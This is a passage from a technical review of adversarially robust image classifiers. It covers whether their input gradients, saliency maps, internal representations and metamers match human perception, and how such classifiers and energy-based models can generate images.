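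From this, the researchers hypothesize that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie on the *signal manifold*, meaning that they follow plausible changes to the signal. The mathematics doesn't establish that link to human perception. The distinction between signal and background also disappears in some datasets. When there are many varied classes, the background may help to predict the label, and then even the ideal gradient would highlight the whole picture.

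A small experiment supports the idea that robust networks ignore distractors. Srinivas and colleagues randomly placed the letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit, so the letter carried no information about the label. They added noise to either the digit or the letter and measured how much the output changed. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

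### Measuring alignment

Nobody has a Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs, so the researchers measured alignment by comparing the network's input gradient with the *score*, $\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)$, the direction in which an image becomes more probable. They estimated the score with a diffusion model. If $D(x,\sigma)$ is the model's attempt to remove noise of level $\sigma$ from $x$, the score is approximately $(D(x,\sigma)-x)/\sigma^2$. They compared the score and the gradient using LPIPS, a measure of how similar two pictures look that is based on AlexNet's activations. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had asked for human experiments, but no people took part in this study, so it substitutes for those experiments only as far as LPIPS predicts human judgement.

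Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including gradient penalties and randomized smoothing, at increasing strengths. They estimated a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image and compared how the networks responded to random steps on and off the manifold. Their results fall into three regimes:

- *Weak robustness*: the networks are accurate but respond more to off-manifold steps than to on-manifold ones, and their gradients look like noise.
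- *Bayes-aligned robustness*: sensitivity to off-manifold steps has fallen, sensitivity to on-manifold steps has hardly changed, and the networks are still accurate. Their gradients resemble the score most closely.
- *Excessive robustness*: the networks have also become insensitive to on-manifold steps, accuracy drops steeply, and the gradients resemble the score less.

The same rise and fall appeared on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers say that off-manifold robustness correlates well with alignment, but they show only curves, with no correlation coefficient. In the excessive regime, off-manifold robustness and alignment move in opposite directions. The accuracy loss there fits their argument about the penalty, which predicts that on-manifold insensitivity reduces accuracy.

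The evidence is less exact than the theory for two reasons. First, the on-manifold and off-manifold steps had the same length. With 128 directions on the manifold and 2,944 off it, a network whose gradient pointed in a random direction would respond equally to both kinds of small step, even though about 96% of the gradient's squared length would lie off the manifold. A network that responds less to off-manifold steps has a gradient closer to the manifold than chance, but most of that gradient could still lie off it. Second, the score includes the distractor, which the ideal classifier's gradient leaves out. The comparison therefore tests whether gradients resemble plausible changes to an image. Only the experiment with the letter "A" tests whether networks ignore the irrelevant ones.

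*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites the theory as a reason to use adversarially trained networks when searching for a realistic change to an image that would alter a classifier's decision.

### Does training for readable gradients produce robustness?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the usual experiment. They trained networks on unmodified images only and added a second term to the loss:

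$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{t}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f(x)_t,\;g(x,t)\big)\Big).$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is small when the gradient for each class $t$ points in the same direction as a target $g(x,t)$ that the researchers supply. They tried four targets. Three point from the image $x$ toward a representative of class $t$: one arbitrary training image, the average of the class's training images, or the image closest to $x$ in a sample from the class. The fourth, computed with diffusion models, is the score for class $t$ minus the score for images in general.

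They checked the resulting gradients by eye and by following them for many steps, and they tested the networks with AutoAttack. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unmodified | L2 budget 0.5 | L-infinity budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Target: one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Target: class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
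| Target: nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Target: diffusion scores | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

The method did even better where adversarial training does poorly. For a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, diffusion-score targets gave 61.02% accuracy under the L2 attack, compared with 42.99% for L2 adversarial training. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the best L2 accuracy was 65.96% with diffusion-score targets and 46.33% with adversarial training. Adding the gradient term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy at 8/255 from 43.54% to 45.78%.

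Ganz and colleagues conclude that the link between aligned gradients and robustness runs in both directions. The first three targets suggest another explanation. If a class's gradient always points toward a fixed picture $r$, the class score can depend only on the distance between the image $x$ and $r$, and such a score changes slowly as the image changes. The trained networks only approximate this property, but it would make them harder to fool even if $r$ meant nothing to a person. Using a single arbitrary picture per class, which only crudely represents what people see in that class, still gave 46.63% accuracy under the L2 attack. Separating the two explanations would require training a network toward gradients that vary just as smoothly but look meaningless.

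Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalized the size of the gradient and left its direction free. An attack with an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by roughly

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\nabla_x L^\top\delta=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values. Making that sum small on unmodified images should therefore give some protection. Earlier researchers had found this approach much weaker than adversarial training, but on ImageNet, with a Swin vision transformer and a budget of 4/255, it came close. The network kept 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training, at about 60% of the computing cost. Accuracy on unmodified images was similar, at 77.78% and 77.20%.

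The earlier failures seem to come largely from ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, so the gradient of a ReLU network changes abruptly. Under the gradient penalty, a ResNet-50 reached only 6.82% robust accuracy with ReLU but 30.00% with GeLU, a smooth alternative. Switching to GeLU improved adversarial training by only about one point.

The networks trained with the gradient penalty also had readable gradients, even though the loss didn't specify what they should look like. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how well each network's saliency map matched the edges in the picture. The average correlation was $-0.45$ for a standard network and $+0.56$ for both the gradient-penalty network and an adversarially trained one.

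They then trained a network to point its class gradients toward the image's edges, without directly limiting the gradients' size. It kept 35.02% accuracy under the same attack, compared with zero for standard training, and they take this as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. But this network's saliency maps had a correlation of 0.61 with the edges, slightly higher than the adversarially trained network's, and it was about 21 points less robust. Gradient direction affects robustness, but a gradient's resemblance to the image doesn't determine how robust the network is.

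### Why the maps are sparse

Adversarially trained networks often have *sparse* saliency maps, in which a few pixels have large values and most are near zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a theory of this. The theory rests on the same formula, in which training against L-infinity attacks acts like a penalty on the L1 norm of the gradient. Of two gradients with the same L2 length, the sparser one usually has the smaller L1 norm. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(0.71,0.71)$ both have an L2 length of about 1, but their L1 norms are 1 and 1.42.

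The theorem concerns two-layer ReLU networks that separate two classes. The amount of data and the width of the network grow without limit, while the attack budget and the strength of weight decay shrink to zero at matching rates. Under these conditions, the trained networks approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among all such classifiers, minimizes

$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

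Here $\mu$ is the distribution of the images, $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures how large the weights must be to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to attack budget. The result holds for a subsequence of the trained networks. When several classifiers are equally accurate, adversarial training in effect selects one with a small average L1 gradient.

The prediction held in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, where larger L-infinity budgets gave sparser gradients with smaller L1 norms. Some sparsity appeared even at budgets too small to reduce ordinary accuracy noticeably. The proof doesn't cover these deep networks, and it applies to a variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for particular loss functions.

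Training against L2 attacks did not make gradients sparser in Lunk and colleagues' tests. This fits their theory, since an L2 attack corresponds to a penalty on the gradient's ordinary length, which doesn't favor sparse gradients. Sparsity therefore can't be what makes gradients readable in general, because L2-trained and smoothed networks also have perceptually aligned gradients. The theory accounts only for sparsity, although Lunk and colleagues present it as an explanation of perceptual alignment too.

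### Is a readable gradient a faithful explanation?

A standard network's noisy gradient is as accurate as a robust network's readable one, since each correctly describes how its own network responds to small changes in the input. The standard gradient looks like noise at least partly because the network relies on patterns that people can't see. Robust training makes gradients readable by changing the network, so the new gradients describe only the new network. A doctor who wants to know why a standard model misclassified a scan won't find the answer in the gradients of a robust replacement.

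A gradient can also look right while giving little information about the network's decision. The edge target that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used is the same for every class, and it includes the outlines of objects unrelated to the label. If a network's gradients matched this target perfectly, they would look like a neat drawing of the image whichever class the network predicted.

It also matters which gradient someone displays. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. This is true of the gradients of the class scores, which a network computes before turning them into probabilities, because adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score adds $\nabla g(x)$ to every gradient but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The 2026 paper states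 that robust classifiers resist such changes because their training attacks depend on the gradients. This can't be true of score gradients, since adding $g$ to every score of a robust network also leaves its loss, and every attack based on that loss, unchanged. Gradients of the loss avoid the problem, as do differences between two classes' score gradients, where $\nabla g$ cancels out.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured several qualities of saliency maps separately. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the Gini index, a measure of sparsity, from 0.49 to 0.68 and made the maps change less when the researchers added noise to the image. But the maps became less stable relative to the network's output, so they could change noticeably even when the prediction and class scores stayed nearly the same. Their measure of this instability rose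 from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST.

Blurring the activations in an early layer during adversarial training lowered these figures only slightly on CIFAR-10, to 2.54 and 11.77. Bhusal and colleagues also tested faithfulness by removing the pixels that a map ranks highest and checking how the prediction changes. They report only that blurring did not reduce faithfulness, not that it improved it. In a study with 65 participants, people rated the maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and more trustworthy. These ratings measure how convincing people find the maps, but nobody can tell by looking at a map whether the network relied on the highlighted pixels.

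## Are the internal representations of robust models closer to human perception?

The input gradient describes how a network responds to small changes in a picture. A harder test of similarity to human vision is whether the network and a person treat the same pictures as alike, even when the pixels differ greatly. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, by Engstrom and colleagues, began this line of work by studying the activations in the last hidden layer.

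Researchers have made three separate claims about the representations of robust models. A representation is *invertible* if someone can use it to reconstruct a picture that looks like the original. It is *readable* if its individual coordinates respond to things people can name. It is *human-like* if it groups and separates pictures as people do. None of these properties guarantees the others. For example, a list of pixel values is perfectly invertible, but it doesn't group pictures as people do.

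### Recovering an image from its representation

A ResNet-50 reduces the 150,528 color values of an ImageNet input image to 2,048 activations, which means many different images must share nearly the same representation. Representation inversion, which Ilyas and colleagues used to build their robustified dataset, changes a source image or random noise until its representation matches that of a target image. Engstrom and colleagues ran it for 10,000 steps, with no effective limit on the size of the change, on a standard ResNet-50 and on one adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3.0. Inverting the standard model usually gave an image that still looked like the source, even though its representation nearly matched the target's. The images from the robust model looked like the target regardless of where the search started.

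The two-coordinate example used earlier for the Gaussian model shows how this can happen. Let the first coordinate be the visible content, the second a faint texture, and the representation a single weighted sum of the two. The source is $(-1,-0.2)$ and the target is $(1,0.2)$. With the standard weights $(1,20)$, gradient descent matches the target's sum at about $(-0.98, 0.30)$, which changes the texture but leaves the visible content almost as it was. With the weights that are most accurate under attack, $(1,0.57)$, it stops at about $(0.68, 0.76)$, where the visible content is close to the target's. The second path is also almost four times as long.

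Engstrom and colleagues found the same difference in distance when they limited how far the image could move from the source. A small change brought the standard model's representation close to the target's, but the robust model needed a limit far larger than its training budget. Adversarial training explains why small changes fail on the robust model, but it guarantees nothing for changes this large, so they suggest that two pictures may have to look alike for a robust model to represent them alike. The evidence is that gradient descent found no exceptions, though another search method might.

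Inversion also worked on images from classes missing from the training data, and even on random kaleidoscope patterns. The robust model was trained on only nine broad animal classes, so its representation keeps much more information than is needed to tell those classes apart.

Being able to invert any representation makes it possible to blend two photographs. Engstrom and colleagues took points along the straight line between the two photographs' representations and searched for an image whose representation matched each point. The resulting images changed gradually from one photograph to the other. Averaging the pixels instead leaves both photographs faintly visible, as in a double exposure.

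The robust models with these properties were less accurate than standard models. On the full ImageNet dataset, the robust model classified 57.90% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the standard one. On Restricted ImageNet, the robust model classified 92.39% correctly, compared with 98.01% for the standard one.

### Reading and adding single features

Feature visualization changes an image to raise a single coordinate of the representation. On standard models, it usually needs regularization, such as small random shifts of the image during the search or penalties for rough textures. The resulting images look better but are harder to interpret, because a recognizable shape may come from the practitioner's assumptions about natural images rather than from the network.

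Engstrom and colleagues obtained recognizable features from the robust model after 200 gradient steps without any of these aids. For a given coordinate, the search produced the same kind of feature whether it started from noise or from different photographs. The test photographs that activated the coordinate most strongly also contained that feature, which is a useful check because the search had not altered them.

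The same search can add a feature to a photograph. It starts from the photograph and raises the chosen coordinate until that coordinate exceeds all the others. Stopping this early leaves most of the original picture intact. The researchers used this method to give animals stripes or red limbs.

The examples support the claim that these coordinates are readable, but they do not show that each one is a basic unit of the network's computation. Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units in standard networks looked as meaningful as single units, and Engstrom and colleagues do not report the same comparison for robust networks. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions also cannot give each feature its own coordinate. The evidence consists only of sample images that the researchers judged themselves.

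### Can people recognize what a network treats as the same?

Two lights made of different wavelengths can look the same color. Vision scientists use the term metamers for stimuli that differ physically but that an observer cannot tell apart. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc et al., 2023) applies the idea to neural networks. A *model metamer* is an input that produces almost the same activations in a network as a natural photograph or sound.

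Making a metamer is representation inversion with stricter controls. Feather and colleagues always started from noise, to avoid favoring any class, and matched the photograph's activations at several stages of each network. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's more closely than the activations of two randomly chosen images matched each other, as measured across a million such pairs.

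They then asked people to identify what the metamers showed. The stimuli came from 400 photographs in 16 categories, such as bears, chairs and trucks. Online participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 icons, so random guesses would be right 6.25% of the time. Each experiment had about 20 participants, and the image experiments had 270 in total. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people identified 88.8% of natural photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

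People's recognition of metamers from ten standard networks fell from stage to stage and was near chance at the latest stages. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise, although the networks still confidently classified them in the right category. Neither training without labels nor training networks to rely more on shape than on texture solved the problem.

Feather and colleagues tested adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and an older network, AlexNet, with 20 participants for each architecture. People recognized the metamers of every robust version significantly more often than those of the standard network. The effect was large, with a partial eta-squared (which compares the variation due to the type of training with the unexplained variation) above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training with random perturbations of equal size gave no comparable benefit. But late-stage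 metamers remained harder to recognize than photographs for every network tested. Participants also chose from 16 icons, which makes recognition look better than it is, because a badly distorted bird may still look more like a bird than like an oven.

Robust speech-recognition networks showed a similar improvement when people had to identify a word from 793 possibilities. Perturbing the sound wave during training helped in four of five cases. Perturbing a later stage of processing, which represents the energy at each frequency over time, helped more.

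The improvement was not guaranteed. Adversarial training penalizes a network for responding to changes that people ignore, whereas a network with unrecognizable metamers fails to respond to changes that are obvious to people. More robustness also did not reliably bring more recognizable metamers. Robustness and metamer recognizability had a correlation of 0.73 across 26 vision networks, but this mostly reflected the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

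Feather and colleagues also gave each network's metamers to the other networks. Metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50 were generally as unrecognizable to other networks as to people, but other networks recognized metamers from robust networks more often. People tended to recognize the same metamers that other networks did. Much of the difference between a standard network and human vision is therefore specific to that network, and adversarial training seems to remove some of it.

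When the researchers added a smoothness penalty of the kind used in feature visualization to the search, people recognized a standard AlexNet's metamers more often, but still less often than metamers made from a robust AlexNet without a penalty. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' view that the readable images come from the network itself.

### Using a robust network to change what people see

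If a robust network responds to the same features as people, it should predict which small changes to an image will alter human judgments. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested this with 119 online participants, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the nine Restricted ImageNet categories. Guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

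The researchers used PGD to alter photographs with a standard ResNet-50 or with one of three robust versions, trained with L2 budgets of 1.0, 3.0 and 10.0. Their main test allowed changes up to an L2 length of 30, less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which they estimate at 130. They report that people can still recognize images after random noise of this size is added. But the change is clearly visible. Spread evenly over the picture, it moves every color value by about 20 on the 0-to-255 scale. The limit of 30 is also ten times the L2 budget used to train the most effective network.

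When the researchers used that network, trained at 3.0, to shift photographs away from their original class, participants chose a different category about 90% of the time. Changes of the same size designed with the standard network had little effect. The researchers also shifted each photograph toward a specific new category, and participants chose that category 60% of the time. When the researchers instead blended in part of a real photograph from the target category, with the same limit on the change, participants' answers stayed at the baseline level.

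The targeted changes also worked on other starting images. Participants chose the intended category for 55% of pictures collected from the internet and social media, and for 70% of images that began as random noise. The results of the disruption experiment varied little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the effect does not depend on people having too little time to look.

Gaziv and colleagues call these nearby images "wormholes" and describe people's sensitivity to them as a "bug" in human vision. The "bug" description is doubtful. If a change adds visible cat features to a picture of a dog, a person who answers "cat" may be reporting the new picture accurately. It is surprising that the pixels need to change so little, and that a network trained only on labels and attacks can find the right changes.

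The experiment is good evidence that some directions that matter to a robust network also matter to people. It cannot show how many directions matter to people but not to the network, because every image was chosen using the network. People also typically needed changes about twice as large as a separately trained robust network did to be equally disrupted. Training at 10.0 instead of 3.0 made changes of the same size less effective on people, so more robust training does not always bring a network closer to human judgments.

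### Broader tests of human likeness

Metamers and altered photographs each test one aspect of perception. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, October 2025) looked for a general relationship between robustness and similarity to human perception by comparing 144 vision models on 105 tests from Brain-Score, a public collection of benchmarks. The neural benchmarks compare a model's activations with recordings from the visual cortex, and the behavioral ones compare a model's responses with people's. The engineering benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on difficult or distorted pictures, which isn't a direct comparison with people.

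The researchers averaged each model's scores within each group and compared the averages with the model's accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy the averages explained at three L-infinity budgets.

| Average score | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioral | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

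None of the relationships was statistically significant at 1/255. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages did. For example, robust models processed texture more like humans do, and models that could recognize objects without their overall structure tended to be less robust. But with 105 benchmarks, some will correlate with robustness by chance.

These results show that human-like models are not necessarily secure, but they don't contradict the metamer experiments. Feather and colleagues compared networks that had the same architecture but different training. Hoak and colleagues compared a mixed collection of models, only some of them adversarially trained, so differences in architecture, data and method could hide the effect of adversarial training. They also used much smaller attack budgets than usual, so that the models' accuracies would differ instead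 of all falling toward zero.

The study also raises doubt about one of Feather and colleagues' comparisons. They had found two modified AlexNets that appeared equally robust, although people recognized one network's metamers much more often. The less recognizable metamers came from a VOneNet, whose first stage is modeled on the visual cortex. Hoak and colleagues excluded all seven VOneNets because AutoAttack could not run on them properly, and they suspect that earlier tests had overestimated these networks' robustness. If so, the two AlexNets may not have been equally robust.

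Human likeness may also depend on learning which images are probable. An ordinary classifier learns only to predict labels, even with adversarial training. Generative models do learn how probable images are, and Feather and colleagues suggested that they might have more recognizable metamers. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) combined both goals in joint energy-based models, which use one network to classify images and estimate their probability. A setting $\alpha$ controls the balance, from 0 for pure classification to 1 for pure image modeling, without changing the architecture.

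They trained models at 11 settings and compared them with people on six benchmarks. The best setting was always in between:

- For marking the parts of a picture that people find informative, it was about 0.3.
- For judging how glossy a surface looks, it was 0.5.
- For judging whether two image patches look alike, it was 0.6.
- For reproducing how people's answers vary on ambiguous pictures, it was 0.8.

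The other two benchmarks test whether a model makes the same errors as people on distorted pictures and whether it classifies by shape or by texture. The best setting for both was also near the middle.

The purely generative model's result is less informative than it looks, because a model trained without labels has no basis for naming objects and was bound to do badly on benchmarks that require a category. The researchers left this model out of one analysis of shape and texture because its scores were unreliable. On that benchmark, the preference for shape kept rising as $\alpha$ increased, but the middle setting scored best because the comparison also counted accuracy.

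The pure-classification end is more relevant here, since adversarial training normally involves only classification. Adding some image modeling improved agreement with people on every benchmark. But Chang Ortega and colleagues did not include adversarially trained classifiers in this comparison, and by robustness they mean performance on distorted pictures, not under attack. Their study therefore doesn't show whether adversarial training and image modeling correct the same differences from human vision. The best settings also ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, which makes it hard to treat human likeness as a single quantity.

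### Measuring distance with a robust network

A representation can be useful without matching human perception in every respect. One application is the *counterfactual explanation*, which shows how an input would have to change for a model to make a different decision. The usual method looks for an image $x$ that the classifier $f$ assigns to a new class $y'$ and that stays close to the original $x^\star$:

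$$\min_x\; r(x^\star,x)+\lambda\,\ell(f(x),y').$$

Here $r$ is a measure of distance and $\ell$ is the classification loss. If $r$ measures pixel differences, the solution may be an adversarial example, which satisfies the formula without any change that is meaningful to a person.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, from January 2026, replaces pixel distance with distance in the hidden layers of a robust network. It also searches only among images that a generator $g$ can produce. The generator is a StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture. The method looks for a path $z_0,\dots,z_T$ from the original picture to one in the new class, and gives each path a cost:

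$$E=\frac12\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\delta t}\big\|h_k(g(z_{i+1}))-h_k(g(z_i))\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $h_k$ denotes the activations of the robust network's layer $k$, the weight $w_k$ keeps large layers from dominating, and $\delta t$ is $1/T$. Because the formula squares the length of each step, the sum is smaller for short paths made of even steps. Two steps of length 2 give $4+4=8$, whereas steps of 1 and 3 give $1+9=10$. A path with a small sum, or *geodesic*, therefore changes the picture gradually, without sudden jumps in the robust network's representation.

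The search runs in two phases:

1. Fix the start at the original picture and the end at an example of the new class, then adjust the points between them to lower the cost.
2. Release the end point and add the classification loss, with a weight $\lambda$ that grows over time. At regular intervals, find the point on the path that is closest to the original and already belongs to the new class, make it the new end point, and continue with the shorter path.

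The second phase pulls the end of the path back toward the original picture while keeping the new label. The researchers report that the method outperformed earlier ones on three image datasets. They use the method to explain standard classifiers and use the robust network only to measure distance.

This division of labor avoids replacing the classifier, but it can hide the reason for a decision. The robust network responds weakly to the faint patterns that standard classifiers often use, and the method is designed to avoid changes that exploit them. If a classifier called an animal a cat because of an invisible texture, the counterfactual might instead change the shape of the animal's ears. That would correctly show one visible change that alters the decision, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on the ears.

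## Can a classifier trained for robustness generate images?

Following a robust network's input gradient for many steps makes recognizable features of the chosen class appear in the image. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) built a set of image-making tools on this effect in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. For each dataset, they used one adversarially trained ResNet-50 that had learned only to label photographs.

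### From a rough seed to a picture

Gradient steps from the same starting point always end at the same image, so the variety has to come from the start. To generate an image of class $y$, the researchers did the following:

1. Compute the mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$ of the pixel values in the class's training images.
2. Draw a random seed $x_0$ from the normal distribution with that mean and covariance. The seed has roughly the right colors in roughly the right places, but no clear shapes.
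3. Run PGD from the seed to lower the loss for label $y$, staying within an L2 budget:

$$x=\arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2\le\varepsilon}L(x',y).$$

Step 3 is an ordinary targeted attack with an oversized perturbation budget. For ImageNet, the attack took 60 steps of length 1 within a budget of 40, about 13 times the budget used in training. The classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

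The same loop performs other tasks when the starting image or the objective changes. In inpainting, which fills in a missing region, the starting image is the damaged photograph $x$, and a mask $m$ equals 1 where pixels are missing. The search minimizes

$$L(x',y)+\lambda\,\|(x-x')\odot(1-m)\|_2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The second term penalizes changes to the undamaged part. The method needs the correct label, but the classifier can usually predict it from the damaged picture. When the reconstruction differed from the original, it often still looked plausible.

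For super-resolution, which adds detail to a small image, the researchers enlarged the image by repeating pixels and then adjusted it to raise its class score, keeping the total change small. On Restricted ImageNet images shrunk eightfold, this gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53 decibels, compared with 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard way of enlarging images. The difference means roughly 5% less squared error. The results looked much sharper than a 5% difference suggests, so much of the added detail must be plausible for the class without matching the original photograph.

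Image translation turns a picture from one category into another, such as a horse into a zebra. The researchers trained a robust classifier to tell the two categories apart, then changed a picture to raise the classifier's score for the other category. This required no matched pairs of pictures. They also turned hand-drawn sketches into pictures of animals, and painted single features such as grass onto part of a photograph by changing that part to raise one coordinate of the classifier's representation.

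### A high score from another classifier

Santurkar and colleagues measured image quality with the Inception Score, which is high when Inception, a standard classifier, labels each generated image confidently and the labels vary from image to image. They compared their results with those of two generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. One of the two was BigGAN, the leading model at the time.

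| Images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

The robust classifier beat BigGAN's Inception Score on ImageNet, although the two produced images of different sizes. But the Inception Score doesn't compare generated images with real ones, and a generator that repeated the same convincing picture for each class would get a nearly perfect score. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does compare them, by measuring how far the distribution of Inception's activations on generated images is from their distribution on real images. Lower is better, and the robust classifier's FID was 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4.

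Santurkar and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that their images are in effect adversarial examples. Because attacks transfer between models, Inception is also likely to label the images with high confidence, whether or not they look real. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, found many of the images very noisy and some apparently blended from several images. GANs were meanwhile improving on both measures. Ravuri (2019) reported that a later version, BigGAN-deep, approached the scores of real data, but added that the images' usefulness in other tasks is what ultimately matters.

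### Reading a classifier as an energy model

A classifier gives an image $x$ a score $f(x)[y]$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp f(x)[y]}{\sum_{y'}\exp f(x)[y']}.$$

*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) showed that a classifier's class scores can also describe how probable the image itself is. An energy-based model assigns every image $x$ an energy $E(x)$ and gives lower-energy images higher probability: $p(x)=\exp(-E(x))/Z$. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, but nobody can calculate it for images.

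Suppose that $\exp(f(x)[y])/Z$ is the joint probability of image $x$ and label $y$. Adding it up over all labels gives the probability of the image, so the energy must be

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_y\exp f(x)[y].$$

Dividing the joint probability by the probability of the image cancels $Z$ and returns the usual class probabilities, so the classifier's predictions stay the same. For example, an image with scores of 3 and 1 for two classes gets class probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so does an image with scores of 5 and 3. Under the energy reading, the second image is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the first.

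This suggests why raising a class score can generate images. If the energies match the data, a higher score for "dog" means a more probable picture of a dog. Ordinary training doesn't make them match, because adding the same amount to all of an image's class scores changes its energy but not the loss.

The explanation is also incomplete for robust classifiers. Santurkar and colleagues' loop lowers the classification loss, which equals $E(x,y)-E(x)$, where $E(x,y)=-f(x)[y]$ is the energy of the image and label together and $E(x)$ is the energy of the image alone. The loss can fall because the image becomes a more probable picture of a dog or because it becomes a less probable picture overall. Only experiments can show whether adversarial training gives a network sensible energies.

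### Training the energies directly

Grathwohl and colleagues trained a network to get the energies right, and called the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM. Its objective splits into two parts:

$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x).$$

Ordinary classification training handles the first part. For the second, the network generates images by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting each pixel to lower the energy, adding a little random noise at each step. Training then lowers the energy of real photographs and raises the energy of the generated images.

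The JEM paper notes that its training method is similar to adversarial training. Both methods follow the input gradient to create an image that strongly affects the network, then adjust the weights to reduce the effect. The main difference is that PGD stays within a small distance of a real photograph, while JEM's sampler can end up far from any real photograph.

On CIFAR-10, JEM classified 92.9% of test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same type. Most of that gap arises because JEM omits batch normalization. Removing it from the standard network lowered accuracy to 93.6%. JEM's generated images had an Inception Score of 8.76, similar to the 8.59 of a GAN of the time, but their FID of 38.4 was much worse than the GAN's 25.5. On CIFAR-100, JEM's confidence matched its accuracy far more closely than a standard network's did.

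### What adversarial training does to the energies

In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attack changes the energy of a CIFAR-10 image. SADAJEM is a later version of JEM, and TRADES is the variant of adversarial training mentioned earlier.

| Network | Average energy change | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.18 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.28% |
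| SADAJEM | 2.66 | 43.64% |
| Adversarial training | 1.46 | 55.08% |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 56.10% |

The less an attack changes the energy, the more robust the network. Jiang and colleagues take the small change as the source of robustness, but the energy change and the robustness may be nearly the same measurement. Their plots show the energy of an image together with its label, which is the negative of that label's class score. An attack succeeds by lowering the correct class's score relative to the others, so a network that resists attacks will usually show a small change in energy. A network whose scores are small overall will also show a small change.

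Their comparison of real and generated images is more informative about image generation. The energies of the two kinds of image were similar in the JEMs but overlapped much less in the adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training seems to shape the energies near real photographs, where it searches for adversarial examples, but not to make them reliable elsewhere.

Jiang and colleagues then tried to get accuracy, robustness and image generation from one network. Their method, EB-JDAT, keeps JEM's training on real and generated images and adds a search for the perturbation $\tilde x$ that raises the energy most:

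$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde x}\big(E_\theta(\tilde x\mid x)-E_\theta(x)\big)\Big].$$

Training reduces that gap and teaches the network to label the perturbed images correctly. The table compares the CIFAR-10 results with those of earlier joint models and of two methods, JEAT and WEAT, that combine adversarial training with energies. The attack is AutoAttack with L-infinity perturbations.

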